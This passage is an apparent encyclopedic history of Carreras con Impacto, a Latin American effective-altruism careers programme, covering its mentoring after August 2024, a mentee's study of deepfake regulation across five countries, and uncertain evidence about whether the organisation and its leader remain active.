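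Another commenter, Jason, proposed that funders may pay for outreach on existential risk but should not present it as general EA outreach. This is a reasonable standard, and CCI mostly meets it. Its name means only "careers with impact", but the first sentence of its description of itself mentions catastrophic and existential risks.

### After August 2024

The second cohort of mentees was about to finish when the results came out. Alvarado invited readers to its online presentations on 14 September 2024 and promised results about a month later. If it found funding, the team planned to improve the courses, run the mentoring again and start a research training programme with UNAM. Alvarado was most excited about the training programme, which was meant to produce more specialised work, especially in biosecurity and AI. It is unclear whether the programme went ahead.

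The mentoring continued. In its 14-week phase, Pardo Mendoza (2025), an anthropologist by training, studied how governments regulate deepfakes (realistic video or audio faked with AI), completing the project in April 2025. Pardo Mendoza collected 39 definitions of the term, drew 20 keywords from them, and searched for these in 16 laws and policy documents from the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Germany and Australia. Reading the matches in context, they found that only three documents, from the United Kingdom and China, directly addressed malicious deepfakes.

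The project shows what a mentee can do in 14 weeks. Reading the matches was a necessary check, because words such as "content" appear in many laws unrelated to deepfakes. But the sample was small and uneven. Several American documents had disappeared from the online collection that Pardo Mendoza used, and two of the three that remained were proposed laws from 2022 and 2023. In a personal note at the end of the report, Pardo Mendoza wrote that the programme had transformed how they planned their career, and that they wanted to bring social science to work on AI.

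The most recent mention of CCI is from July 2026, when Gelves listed Mónica Ulloa, of Carreras con Impacto and IDB Lab, among the online mentors for the Bogotá hackathon. This suggests CCI still existed in some form, but does not show that its courses were running.

A Brazilian researcher's survey of AI safety work in Latin America, posted on the Forum in mid-2026, does not mention CCI in its main text or acknowledgements. This is only weak evidence that CCI had closed, because the survey also omits AI Safety Colombia, which was active that year, and its author says it covers Mexico thinly and leaves out biosecurity, one of CCI's main subjects. The survey reports that two of the region's best-known programmes had ended, including the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City. It also says that the field depends on one or two foreign funders and could collapse if they withdrew. CCI faces the same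 risk, since its largest known grant came from Open Philanthropy.

The latest dated record of Malagón's work at CCI is the August 2024 results, which list them as first author. They also appeared as a guest speaker for the programme at a New York meet-up for Spanish speakers, but EA NYC's announcement, *Spanish-Speakers Meetup ft. Sandra Malagón*, doesn't give the year. It is not clear whether Malagón still leads CCI.
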